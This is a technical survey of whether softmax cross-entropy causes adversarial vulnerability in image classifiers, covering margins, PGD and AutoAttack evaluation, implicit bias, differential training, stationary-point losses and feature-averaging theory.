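# Softmax cross-entropy, discriminative features and adversarial robustness

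## Background: features, margins and adversarial training

Softmax cross-entropy is the standard loss function for neural networks that sort images into classes. It measures the network's error on a training image as a number that falls towards zero as the predicted probability of the correct class rises towards one. Networks trained with this loss classify ordinary photographs very accurately. But someone who knows the details of such a network can make it misclassify almost any of those photographs by making changes too small to see.

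Researchers disagree about how much of this fragility comes from the loss. The question matters in practice because changing the loss adds almost no computation, whereas training on deliberately altered images, the most dependable remedy so far, multiplies the computation needed for training and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them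 correctly. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size. Some of the altered digits also misled networks with a different design or different training data, so overfitting in one network cannot be the whole explanation.

Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. Take an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $y$, and write $\hat y(x)$ for the class that the network outputs. In the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the altered image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

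$$\hat y(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

provided that $x+\delta$ is still a valid image. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The most common way to measure $\delta$ is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, making 3,072 values in all, each stored as an integer from 0 to 255. The usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted this budget in *RobustBench*, their public ranking of defences (with 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet), because changes of this size should not alter a picture's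 true class. Later work such as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses the same budget. A classifier that resists such changes may still fail under rotations or shifts of colour, so Croce and colleagues call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient.

### From pixels to loss

Suppose that $x$ is a picture of a cat. All the layers of the network except the last turn it into a feature vector $z=Z(x)$, typically a few hundred numbers. The last layer is linear. It holds one weight vector $w_i$ and one offset $b_i$ for each class, and computes from them a score, the logit:

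$$h_i = w_i^\top z + b_i .$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y=-h_y+\log\sum_j e^{h_j}.$$

If the logits are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.17 if the correct class is cat.

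Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so the gradient matters more than the value. Differentiating the formula for $L$ with respect to one logit gives $p_i$ from the logarithm of the sum, and a further $-1$ from the term $-h_y$ if the class is the correct one. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=p_i-1_{\{i=y\}},$$

the vector of probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a vector with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. For the cat picture this comes to −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. A training step therefore pushes the cat logit up and the other two down, and it pushes the dog logit harder than the ship logit because dog is the closer rival.

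The gradient shrinks quickly once the network classifies an image correctly. With only two classes, both entries of the gradient have size $1-p_y$, which depends only on the gap between the two logits. This size is 0.5 at a gap of zero, about 0.0067 at a gap of 5, and about 0.000045 at a gap of 10. An image that the network already classifies correctly with a gap of 10 therefore has almost no further influence on training, even if it lies very close to the decision boundary in pixel space.

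Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing in these formulas, but doubling every logit turns a gap of 5 into a gap of 10 without changing any decision. The gradient that an attacker computes with respect to the pixels contains the same factors, which shrink toward zero as the gap grows. This is one reason an attack on the cross-entropy can stall even when the network is fragile.

### Three margins

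The word "margin" has three meanings in this literature, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them. We can picture the two spaces involved as sheets of paper side by side. The left sheet is the space of all images, where a winding line divides cats from dogs. The right sheet is feature space, where the dividing line is straight because the last layer is linear. A cat picture is a dot on each sheet, and the network maps the left dot to the right one.

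The input margin is the distance from dot to line on the left sheet. The feature margin is the distance from dot to line on the right sheet. The logit margin is a difference between two scores, which is zero on the line and grows as the right-hand dot moves straight away from it. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give formulas for all three, which for a correctly classified image amount to

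$$m_{\text{logit}}=h_y-\max_{j\ne y}h_j,\qquad m_{\text{feature}}=\min_{j\ne y}\frac{h_y-h_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2},$$

$$m_{\text{input}}=\inf\{\|\delta\| : \hat y(x+\delta)\ne y\},$$

where the feature margin is an ordinary Euclidean distance and the input margin uses the same norm as the budget. If the cat and dog logits are 3 and 1, and their weight vectors lie 0.5 apart, the logit margin is 2 and the distance to the cat–dog boundary in feature space is 4. Doubling all the weights and offsets of the last layer doubles the logit margin but leaves the feature margin at 4, because the numerator and the denominator of the fraction double together. The logit and feature margins are proportional only when the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart.

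Of the three margins, only the input margin directly measures robustness. A correctly classified image is safe at budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when its input margin exceeds $\varepsilon$. A wide margin in feature space does not guarantee this by itself, since the network may turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in the features. But nobody can compute the input margin exactly for a deep network of realistic size, whereas the logit margin takes a single pass through the network and the feature margin takes little more. This is a large part of why losses that act on logits and features are appealing. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019), for instance, traces adversarial examples to a poor margin between the decision boundary and the data, and looks for the cause of that poor margin in the last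 layer.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the training images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to minimise the loss on the worst image within the budget instead:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right).$$

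The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it on the resulting images. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no perturbation within the budget could cause a large loss. Any loss can serve as $L$, not only cross-entropy, and researchers may also use one loss to make the perturbations and another to train on them.

An earlier and cheaper version came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who trained on images from a fast attack. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value once, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues found this too weak at larger budgets: the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to a more patient attack. Their own choice was projected gradient descent (PGD),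 which takes many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region, by resetting any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range to the nearest permitted value. Then repeat from step 2.

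For a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8, a random start might give 103. Three upward steps of 2 would then give 105, 107 and 109, and the projection would bring 109 back to 108. Projected gradient descent increases the loss here, which is equivalent to descending on the negative loss.

The loss has many separate peaks, so a search this simple might stop well short of the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of very similar height, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find images with much higher loss, though their experiment could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

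On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Each weight update therefore needs seven extra forward and backward passes, or about eight times the work of ordinary training. Network capacity also matters, because a boundary that keeps clear of a box around each image has to bend more than one that only separates the images. Some of their small networks assigned every image to the same class after training against PGD. A network ten times wider than the standard design reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered test images after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network that they evaluated in most detail reached 87.3% on those images.

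### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find errors that this one missed. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little without the name and settings of the attack. For example, one adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

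Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take those choices out of the hands of a defence's inventors. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and climbs the cross-entropy;
- the same search with a loss made of ratios between logit differences, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
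- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Of 49 published models, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than originally reported, and 13 dropped by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 79.67% under the first attack alone and 40.22% under all four.

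Gaps of that size often point to gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradient doesn't help the attack find adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. A fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence, and Croce and Hein offer theirs as a minimum test. An adaptive attack, whose objective a researcher designs for the specific defence, is a stricter test.

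*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at a budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. Their mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 75.28%, so it still failed on about a quarter of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

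### Three explanations

Some researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to the softmax cross-entropy loss. Nar and colleagues argue that it leaves the decision boundary too close to the training points. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) argues that it scatters the features of each class. These researchers expect a better loss to correct these faults.

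Others think that wide margins and well-separated classes do help, but only when the network learns them on perturbed inputs.

A third group puts the cause in either the function the network computes or the data. Goodfellow and colleagues considered the function too linear. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) summarises the data account, in which networks pick up patterns that predict the class very well but that people cannot interpret.

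## The view that cross-entropy leaves the decision boundary too close to the data

If a straight line can separate two classes, training with cross-entropy by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, converges to the line with the widest possible gap on both sides. This result seems to favour cross-entropy, so researchers who blame the loss for decision boundaries that lie too close to the data have to show where this tendency fails or why it does not carry over to pixels.

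### Why gradient descent widens the margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the result for linear classifiers. Take training points $x_n$ with labels $y_n=\pm1$, and a weight vector $w$ that assigns each point to a class by the sign of $w^\top x_n$. With two classes, softmax cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y_n w^\top x_n})$. If some $w$ classifies every point correctly, then infinitely many do, and the loss has no minimum among them, because doubling $w$ always lowers it further. Training therefore makes $w$ longer without limit. But only the direction of $w$ affects predictions, and the direction settles:

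$$\frac{w(t)}{\|w(t)\|}\to\frac{\hat w}{\|\hat w\|},\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n w^\top x_n\ge1\ \text{for all } n.$$

The vector $\hat w$ is the solution of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that is explicitly trained to maximize the boundary's distance from the nearest training point. The logistic loss has no explicit margin term. The preference for a large margin comes from the training algorithm, and researchers call such a preference an implicit bias.

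A training point's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its logit gap grows. A point with a gap of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a gap of 10. Doubling the weights makes the gaps 10 and 20 and raises the ratio to about 22,000. Eventually only the points nearest the boundary noticeably affect it, and their combined gradient turns it towards the maximum-margin position.

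This takes a very long time. After $t$ steps, the loss is proportional to $1/t$, but the shortfall in the margin is proportional to $1/\log t$. Halving the shortfall left after a thousand steps therefore takes about a million steps. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the length of the last layer's weights doubled, while the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

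They also proved a multiclass version for the full softmax cross-entropy. For deep networks, their theorems cover only special cases, such as training the last layer on fixed features, where the margin is the feature margin. The result also depends on the algorithm. In their experiments, Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach the Euclidean maximum margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites later proofs that methods of this kind instead maximise a margin defined with the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

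### The offset and displaced data

The classifier in the theorem has no offset $b$, so its boundary must pass through the origin. The usual way to add an offset is to append a constant 1 to every point and treat $b$ as one more weight. Gradient descent then converges to the solution with the smallest $\|w\|^2+b^2$, whereas a true maximum-margin classifier minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone. Soudry and colleagues mention this difference briefly, and Nar and colleagues base their case against cross-entropy on it.

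A two-point example shows how much the extra term can shrink the margin. Suppose one class contains the point (1, 11) and the other the point (1, 9). The best boundary is the horizontal line at height 10, which is at distance 1 from both points. This line has $w=(0,1)$ and $b=-10$, so $\|w\|^2+b^2=101$. But $w=(-5,1)$ with $b=-5$ gives the two points the same scores, +1 and −1, and reduces the sum to 51. Gradient descent converges to this second boundary. It still passes through (1, 10), midway between the points, but it rises so steeply that its distance to each point is only $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.20, which is about four-fifths less than the best margin.

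Convergence is slow, so training stops long before the limit, but the margin is already poor when the classifier first gets both points right. Both points have 1 as their first coordinate, and the offset $b$ also multiplies a constant 1, so each training step changes $w_1$ and $b$ by the same amount. If both start at zero, they stay equal, and no boundary with $w_1=b$ that separates the two points can have a margin above 0.20.

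Nar and colleagues' first theorem generalises the example. Suppose that the training points of both classes agree exactly in certain directions: for some perpendicular unit vectors $r_k$, every point has the same component $\Delta_k$ along $r_k$. The points then lie in an affine subspace, a flat set such as a line or a plane that need not contain the origin. Let $\gamma$ be the best possible margin, and let $B$ be the offset that cross-entropy training reaches, with the weights scaled so that the closest scores from the two classes differ by 2. Then

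$$\text{margin}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2}+B^2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}}.$$

The proof is short:

1. At the limit, $w$ equals a weighted sum of points from one class minus a weighted sum of points from the other, and $B$ is the difference between the two totals of those weights.
2. Since every point has component $\Delta_k$ along $r_k$, the vector $w$ has component $B\Delta_k$ along $r_k$.
3. These components do nothing to separate the classes, but they make $w$ longer, and the margin is $1/\|w\|$.
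4. The rest of $w$ still has to separate the classes by itself, so its length is at least $1/\gamma$. Adding the squared lengths gives the bound.

In the example $\gamma=1$, $\Delta=1$ and $B=-5$, and the bound comes to exactly $1/\sqrt{26}$.

The bound is harder to apply than it looks because $B$ depends on the data. Moving the two points sideways to (10, 11) and (10, 9), farther from the origin, raises the margin to about 0.71, because a small change in $w_1$ now supplies most of the offset. Real features also lie near a flat subspace rather than exactly on one. Nar and colleagues offer a corollary for that case, but it fails as stated. For the vertical direction in the original example, with $\Delta=10$, it gives an upper limit of 0.02 on a margin that is actually 0.20.

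Centring the data removes the problem. Subtracting the mean, (1, 10), leaves the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), and cross-entropy training then finds the margin of 1. Many networks already contain layers that do something similar, such as batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's average over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. In most designs, however, a learned shift and a ReLU follow. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the features that reach the last layer usually have averages well above zero again. Normalisation therefore weakens the argument but does not refute it. Another remedy is to let the offset learn faster. In the two-point example, a step size for $b$ one hundred times as large as for $w$ brings the margin to 0.995. Neither remedy changes the loss, which suggests that the problem comes more from how gradient descent handles the offset than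 from cross-entropy itself.

### Do real features lie in a small subspace?

The theorem matters in practice only if the feature vectors of real networks occupy few dimensions. Nar and colleagues prove that if a linear layer produces the features and its weights start at zero, all the feature vectors lie on a single line through the origin, no matter when training stops. Practical networks start from random weights and usually apply a ReLU before the last layer, so the paper's experiment, which trained a four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, is more informative. With gradient descent and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the features lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With Adam or batch normalisation, the first 20 of 84 principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them) accounted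 for almost all the variance.

So the features do occupy few dimensions, though far more than two under common methods. But the bound also requires the features to be displaced from the origin in the unused directions, which a plot of variance does not measure. The batch normalisation result therefore does not show how much margin that network lost.

### Differential training

Nar and colleagues' remedy is to train on differences between points of opposite classes. For a linear classifier with points $x_i$ in one class and $y_j$ in the other, they minimise

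$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\left(1+e^{-w^\top(x_i-y_j)}\right).$$

The subtraction cancels any component that all the points share, and the loss contains no offset. By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, $w$ then converges to the true maximum-margin direction. Afterwards, the midpoint between the lowest score in one class and the highest in the other gives the offset. In the two-point example, the only difference is (0, 2), so $w$ points straight up and the margin is 1.

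The drawback is the large number of pairs. Two CIFAR-10 classes with 5,000 training images each form 25 million pairs. In their experiments, a few percent of the pairs were enough for test accuracy comparable to cross-entropy's. They also proved that for linear classifiers, a single training step on one pair is enough if the gap between the classes is at least five times the diameter of either class.

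This logistic version did not widen the input margin when they applied it to the features of a neural network, so they switched to a squared loss, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(w^\top\phi(x_i)-w^\top\phi(y_j)-1\right)^2.$$

This loss is zero when every pair of scores differs by exactly 1, and it rises if the difference grows larger. In what they call a partial explanation for its success, Nar and colleagues argue that gradient descent with a squared error is more likely to end at a network with a small Lipschitz constant, so a small change in the image can change the features only slightly.

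They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and horses, with a four-layer convolutional network. Both training methods classified all the training images correctly. On unaltered test images, cross-entropy reached 93.65% accuracy and differential training 94.65%. Under PGD, the accuracy of the cross-entropy network collapsed at small perturbations, even on its own training images, while for the differentially trained network PGD found no adversarial examples for most images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the class, gave similar results. The differentially trained network was also nearly as accurate on attacked test images as on attacked training images, whereas networks from adversarial training often do much worse on attacked test images.

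This is an easy test because it uses only two classes and a small network. Both attacks came from a standard software library and were not designed for a network trained on a squared pairwise loss. The comparison also changes two things at once, adding pairs and a squared error. Pairs with a logistic loss had not helped, so the improvement may be unrelated to the offset problem that motivated the method. The natural control would have been a network trained on single images with an ordinary squared error.

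Nar and colleagues concede that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss". When the features fill only a small subspace, any loss on individual points leaves some directions in the weights unpenalized. They also argue that adversarial training only inflates each training point, so cross-entropy would still place the boundary right beside the inflated points. That argument looks too pessimistic for linear classifiers. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss also converges to a maximum-margin direction, where the margin is measured after the worst perturbation.

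### Lower loss with the same boundary

Another criticism of cross-entropy is that the weights keep growing, which can lower the loss without moving the boundary. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model* that cross-entropy does not guarantee a robust boundary, because the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero even when the boundary nearly touches the data. They illustrated this with two classes of points arranged along line segments. As training went on, the low-confidence zone around the boundary narrowed, but the boundary did not move to the middle.

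The argument proves only that weights with a lower loss and the same boundary exist, not that gradient descent leads to them. In the linear case, Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary keeps improving, though very slowly, as the weights grow.

Gao and colleagues' solution is a loss that stops falling at a finite level of confidence. For two classes, with $p$ the predicted probability of the correct class, one version is

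$$L=-\log p+\eta\left(p^2+(1-p)^2\right),\qquad \eta>\tfrac12 .$$

The second term grows as the prediction approaches certainty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at

$$p^*=\frac{\eta+\sqrt{\eta^2+4\eta}}{4\eta}.$$

With $\eta=1$, $p^*$ is about 0.81, a logit gap of 1.44. Any further growth of the weights would raise the loss, so they can stop growing. The condition $\eta>\tfrac12$ keeps $p^*$ below 1. The experiments used a variant with the same property, based on the focal loss, a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to images the network already classifies well.

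They also prove that if the new loss reaches its lowest possible value on every training image, the boundary passes through the midpoint between the features of any two images from different classes. This is much weaker than having the maximum margin. The steep boundary in the example with (1, 11) and (1, 9) also passes through the midpoint, but its margin is a fifth of the best one.

The reported gains are large. For a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues give these accuracies:

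| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Cross-entropy | Stationary-point focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | none | 76.18% | 76.06% |
| FGSM | 0.007 | 70.52% | 90.56% |
| BIM (PGD without the random start) | 8/255 | 12.12% | 71.19% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 8/255 | 0.14% | 50.96% |
| UPGD (a variant of PGD) | 4/255 | 0.12% | 43.28% |

These numbers can't all describe robust accuracy on the same test images. An attack cannot raise accuracy from 76% to 91%, because the unaltered image is within the budget. The attacks may have been run on training images, where accuracy was 100%. UPGD also made the model misclassify more images at 4/255 than PGD did at 8/255. Any adversarial example within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so PGD must have missed some. In a separate comparison, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only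 from 47.8% to 46.7%, but with fifty steps, accuracy at 16/255 fell to 26.7%.

The design of the loss plausibly explains this. Training moves images towards the point where the loss is flat, so an attack that tries to maximise the same loss starts with almost no gradient to follow. If the network is slightly more confident than $p^*$, following the gradient even raises its confidence in the correct class. This would be gradient masking, which the table's results do not distinguish from a wider input margin.

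### Ignoring most of the evidence

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, make nearly the opposite criticism. They looked for changes to an input that people notice at once but that leave the network's output exactly the same, whereas ordinary adversarial examples alter the output through changes people cannot see.

To find them, they built a network that they could run backwards. It turns an image of $d$ numbers into another list of $d$ numbers without losing information. The first $C$ numbers, one per class, serve as the logits $z_s$, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. They combined $z_s$ from one image with $z_n$ from another and ran the network in reverse to produce a new image. It looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. On ImageNet, where their network misclassified 29.5% of images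 (about the same as the older VGG19 network), they could combine almost any visible content with any set of 1,000 logits. A gradient-based search found similar images, with approximately equal logits, for a conventional ResNet-152.

The fault is easier to see in a synthetic test, where a network had to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

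They attribute this to cross-entropy. Minimising the loss increases the information that the logits carry about the label $y$, which they write as the mutual information $I(y;z_s)$. Since the network is reversible, the total information splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

If a few features predict the label on the training images, the loss is close to zero, and other features that indicate the class may stay in $z_n$, which the classifier does not use. Suppose every cat in the training set has both pointed ears and whiskers. A network that uses only the ears reaches the same loss as one that uses both, but it misclassifies a cat if someone changes the ears.

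Their alternative, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from $z_n$ alone. The second classifier learns to predict as well as it can, while the main network learns to classify from $z_s$ and to make the second classifier fail:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\theta_{nc}}\;\Big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log q_{\theta_{nc}}(y\mid z_n)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta$ and $q_{\theta_{nc}}$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the correct class. If training removes all label information from $z_n$, then $z_s$ must contain all of that information. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the logits then keep it even when someone alters the images, provided that the alteration does not make $z_n$ more informative about the label and that knowing $z_n$ does not make $z_s$ more informative about the label.

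The method needs a reversible network, and the theorem does not address a perturbation budget. The altered images also differ greatly from the originals, so they are not adversarial examples under a small fixed budget. A network could use every clue in the picture and still change its answer when each pixel value changes by 3%. Jacobsen and colleagues do show that a network can have a low cross-entropy while ignoring most of the features that identify a cat.

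### Feature averaging

Recent theoretical results are mixed on whether implicit bias makes non-linear neural networks fragile. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. It uses the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the points are correctly classified. Gradient descent converges to the best boundary, at 0, where the input margin is 1. But from almost every starting point, the shortfall in the margin shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, as in linear models. With a common random initialisation that sets the offsets to zero, the boundary starts at the optimum, quickly drifts away and then takes extremely long to return.

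They consider this a serious obstacle and suspect that larger networks do no better. The effect is modest, though. For one range of starting weights, they prove that after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ the boundary is still at least $1/(25+5\ln(1+4\eta t))$ from the optimum. After a million steps with $\eta=0.05$, this guarantees an error of at least only about 0.012, against a margin of 1. The theorem shows that the boundary approaches the optimum slowly, but this alone need not make a network fragile.

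Other work finds a bias towards fragile networks. Frei and colleagues, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), proved that on certain clustered data the solutions favoured by gradient descent classify almost perfectly but fail under small perturbations, although robust networks exist. Li, Pan and colleagues, in *Feature Averaging* (2024), worked out what such a network learns. In their model the data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ are perpendicular to one another and have length $\sqrt d$, and each of the two classes consists of several clusters. For example, one class could be "animal", with separate clusters for cats, dogs and horses.

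A robust network would give each cluster its own neuron. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, from small initial weights, does something else: every neuron for a class learns the average of that class's cluster centres. The network comes to behave like

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j^\top x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j^\top x\Big),$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the sets of clusters in the two classes.

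An attacker starting at the centre of a positive cluster, where $f=d$, can move away from all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones at once. This lowers $f$ by $\sqrt{kd}$ per unit of distance, so $f$ reaches zero after a distance of $d/\sqrt{kd}=\sqrt{d/k}$. A network with one neuron per cluster can withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, since the centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. With 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, the averaging network fails at a distance of about 17.5, while the halfway point between two centres is about 39 away. The disadvantage grows with the number of clusters, because the attacker can spread the perturbation over all of them.

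Li and colleagues then used the same loss, softmax cross-entropy, to train a network to predict the cluster instead of the class, and added up the cluster probabilities to get the class. Gradient descent now aligned each neuron with a single cluster, and the resulting classifier was robust up to a distance of order $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. They also constructed a network for the same cluster-labelling task that has a cross-entropy close to zero but is still fragile. Robustness in this model therefore depends on the labels and the path gradient descent takes, not on the value of the loss. The activation function can also matter. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, that on clustered data a polynomial version of the ReLU leads the idealised, continuous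 form of gradient descent to a robust network.

The theorems of Li and colleagues require the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, a condition that no image dataset comes close to meeting, but their experiments suggest that the pattern extends further. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten. When both were tested on predicting the group, the network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy under PGD with a Euclidean budget. The same was true for handwritten digits grouped into odd and even. But ordinary CIFAR-10 training already uses all ten labels, and the resulting networks still fail almost completely at 8/255. If averaging also explains that failure, it must occur within single classes, among unlabeled features.

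## The view that softmax scatters features, and the losses that gather them around class centres

Nar and colleagues criticise where cross-entropy puts the decision boundary, while Pang and colleagues criticise where it leaves the features. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a low loss means that a feature vector lies well inside the correct class's region, but doesn't determine where in that region.

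Suppose feature space has two dimensions and the last layer has weight vectors (1, 0) for cat and (−1, 0) for dog, with no biases. The logit gap is then twice the first coordinate. Two cat pictures with features at (3, 0) and (3, 500) have the same loss, about 0.0025, although they lie 500 apart. Increasing the first coordinate of either picture's features always lowers its loss further. Pang and colleagues instead want the features of each class packed closely around one point.

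Their reason comes from Schmidt and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an ordinary one, and who suspected that datasets such as CIFAR-10 are too small. Pang and colleagues hope that packing the existing examples more densely in feature space will give each image enough neighbours for robust learning. This is an unproven intuition. Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns the number of independent examples, and moving the features of the same 50,000 images closer together adds none. Density also depends on scale. Dividing every feature by ten and multiplying the last layer's weights by ten would raise the density enormously without changing any prediction.

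### What the density theorem covers

Pang and colleagues define the sample density near a feature vector $z$ of class $y$ as

$$\mathrm{SD}(z)=\frac{\Delta N}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Delta B)}.$$

If $C$ is the loss at $z$, then $\Delta B$ is the set of points in feature space where the loss for class $y$ lies between $C$ and $C+\Delta C$, and $\Delta N$ is the number of training images with features in that set. The definition therefore averages over a shell of nearly constant loss instead of counting the neighbours of $z$. Pang and colleagues justify this by assuming that training changes the density mainly from one shell to the next, because only the loss moves the features.

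To find the volume of a shell they need its shape. They study softmax cross-entropy with logits of the form

$$h_i=-\sigma_i\|z-\mu_i\|_2^2+B_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is a centre for class $i$, $B_i$ is an offset, and $\sigma_i$ sets how steeply the score falls with distance. The usual linear logits are the special case in which all the $\sigma_i$ are equal. With $\mu_i=w_i/2$ and a suitable offset, expanding the square gives $w_i^\top z+b_i$ minus $\|z\|^2$, and this last term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it.

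The exact loss contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over all the wrong classes, so its shells have no simple formula. Pang and colleagues replace this logarithm with the highest wrong logit, $h_{\tilde y}$, so that $L\approx\log(1+e^{h_{\tilde y}-h_y})$. This approximation is exact for two classes, but for ten it can underestimate the loss by up to $\log 9$, about 2.2. The error is largest when all nine wrong classes have the same logit.

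Under this approximation the surfaces of constant loss are spheres whenever the two $\sigma$ values differ. For an image of class $k$ with strongest rival $\tilde k$, Theorem 1 then gives

$$\mathrm{SD}(z)\propto\frac{N_{k,\tilde k}\;p_{k,\tilde k}(C)}{\left[B_{k,\tilde k}+\dfrac{\log(e^{C}-1)}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{\tilde k}}\right]^{\frac{d-1}{2}}} .$$

Here $N_{k,\tilde k}$ is the number of training images with this class and this rival, $p_{k,\tilde k}$ describes how their losses are distributed, and $d$ is the number of feature dimensions. The expression in square brackets is the squared radius of the sphere, and $B_{k,\tilde k}$ is a constant that depends on the two centres, slopes and offsets.

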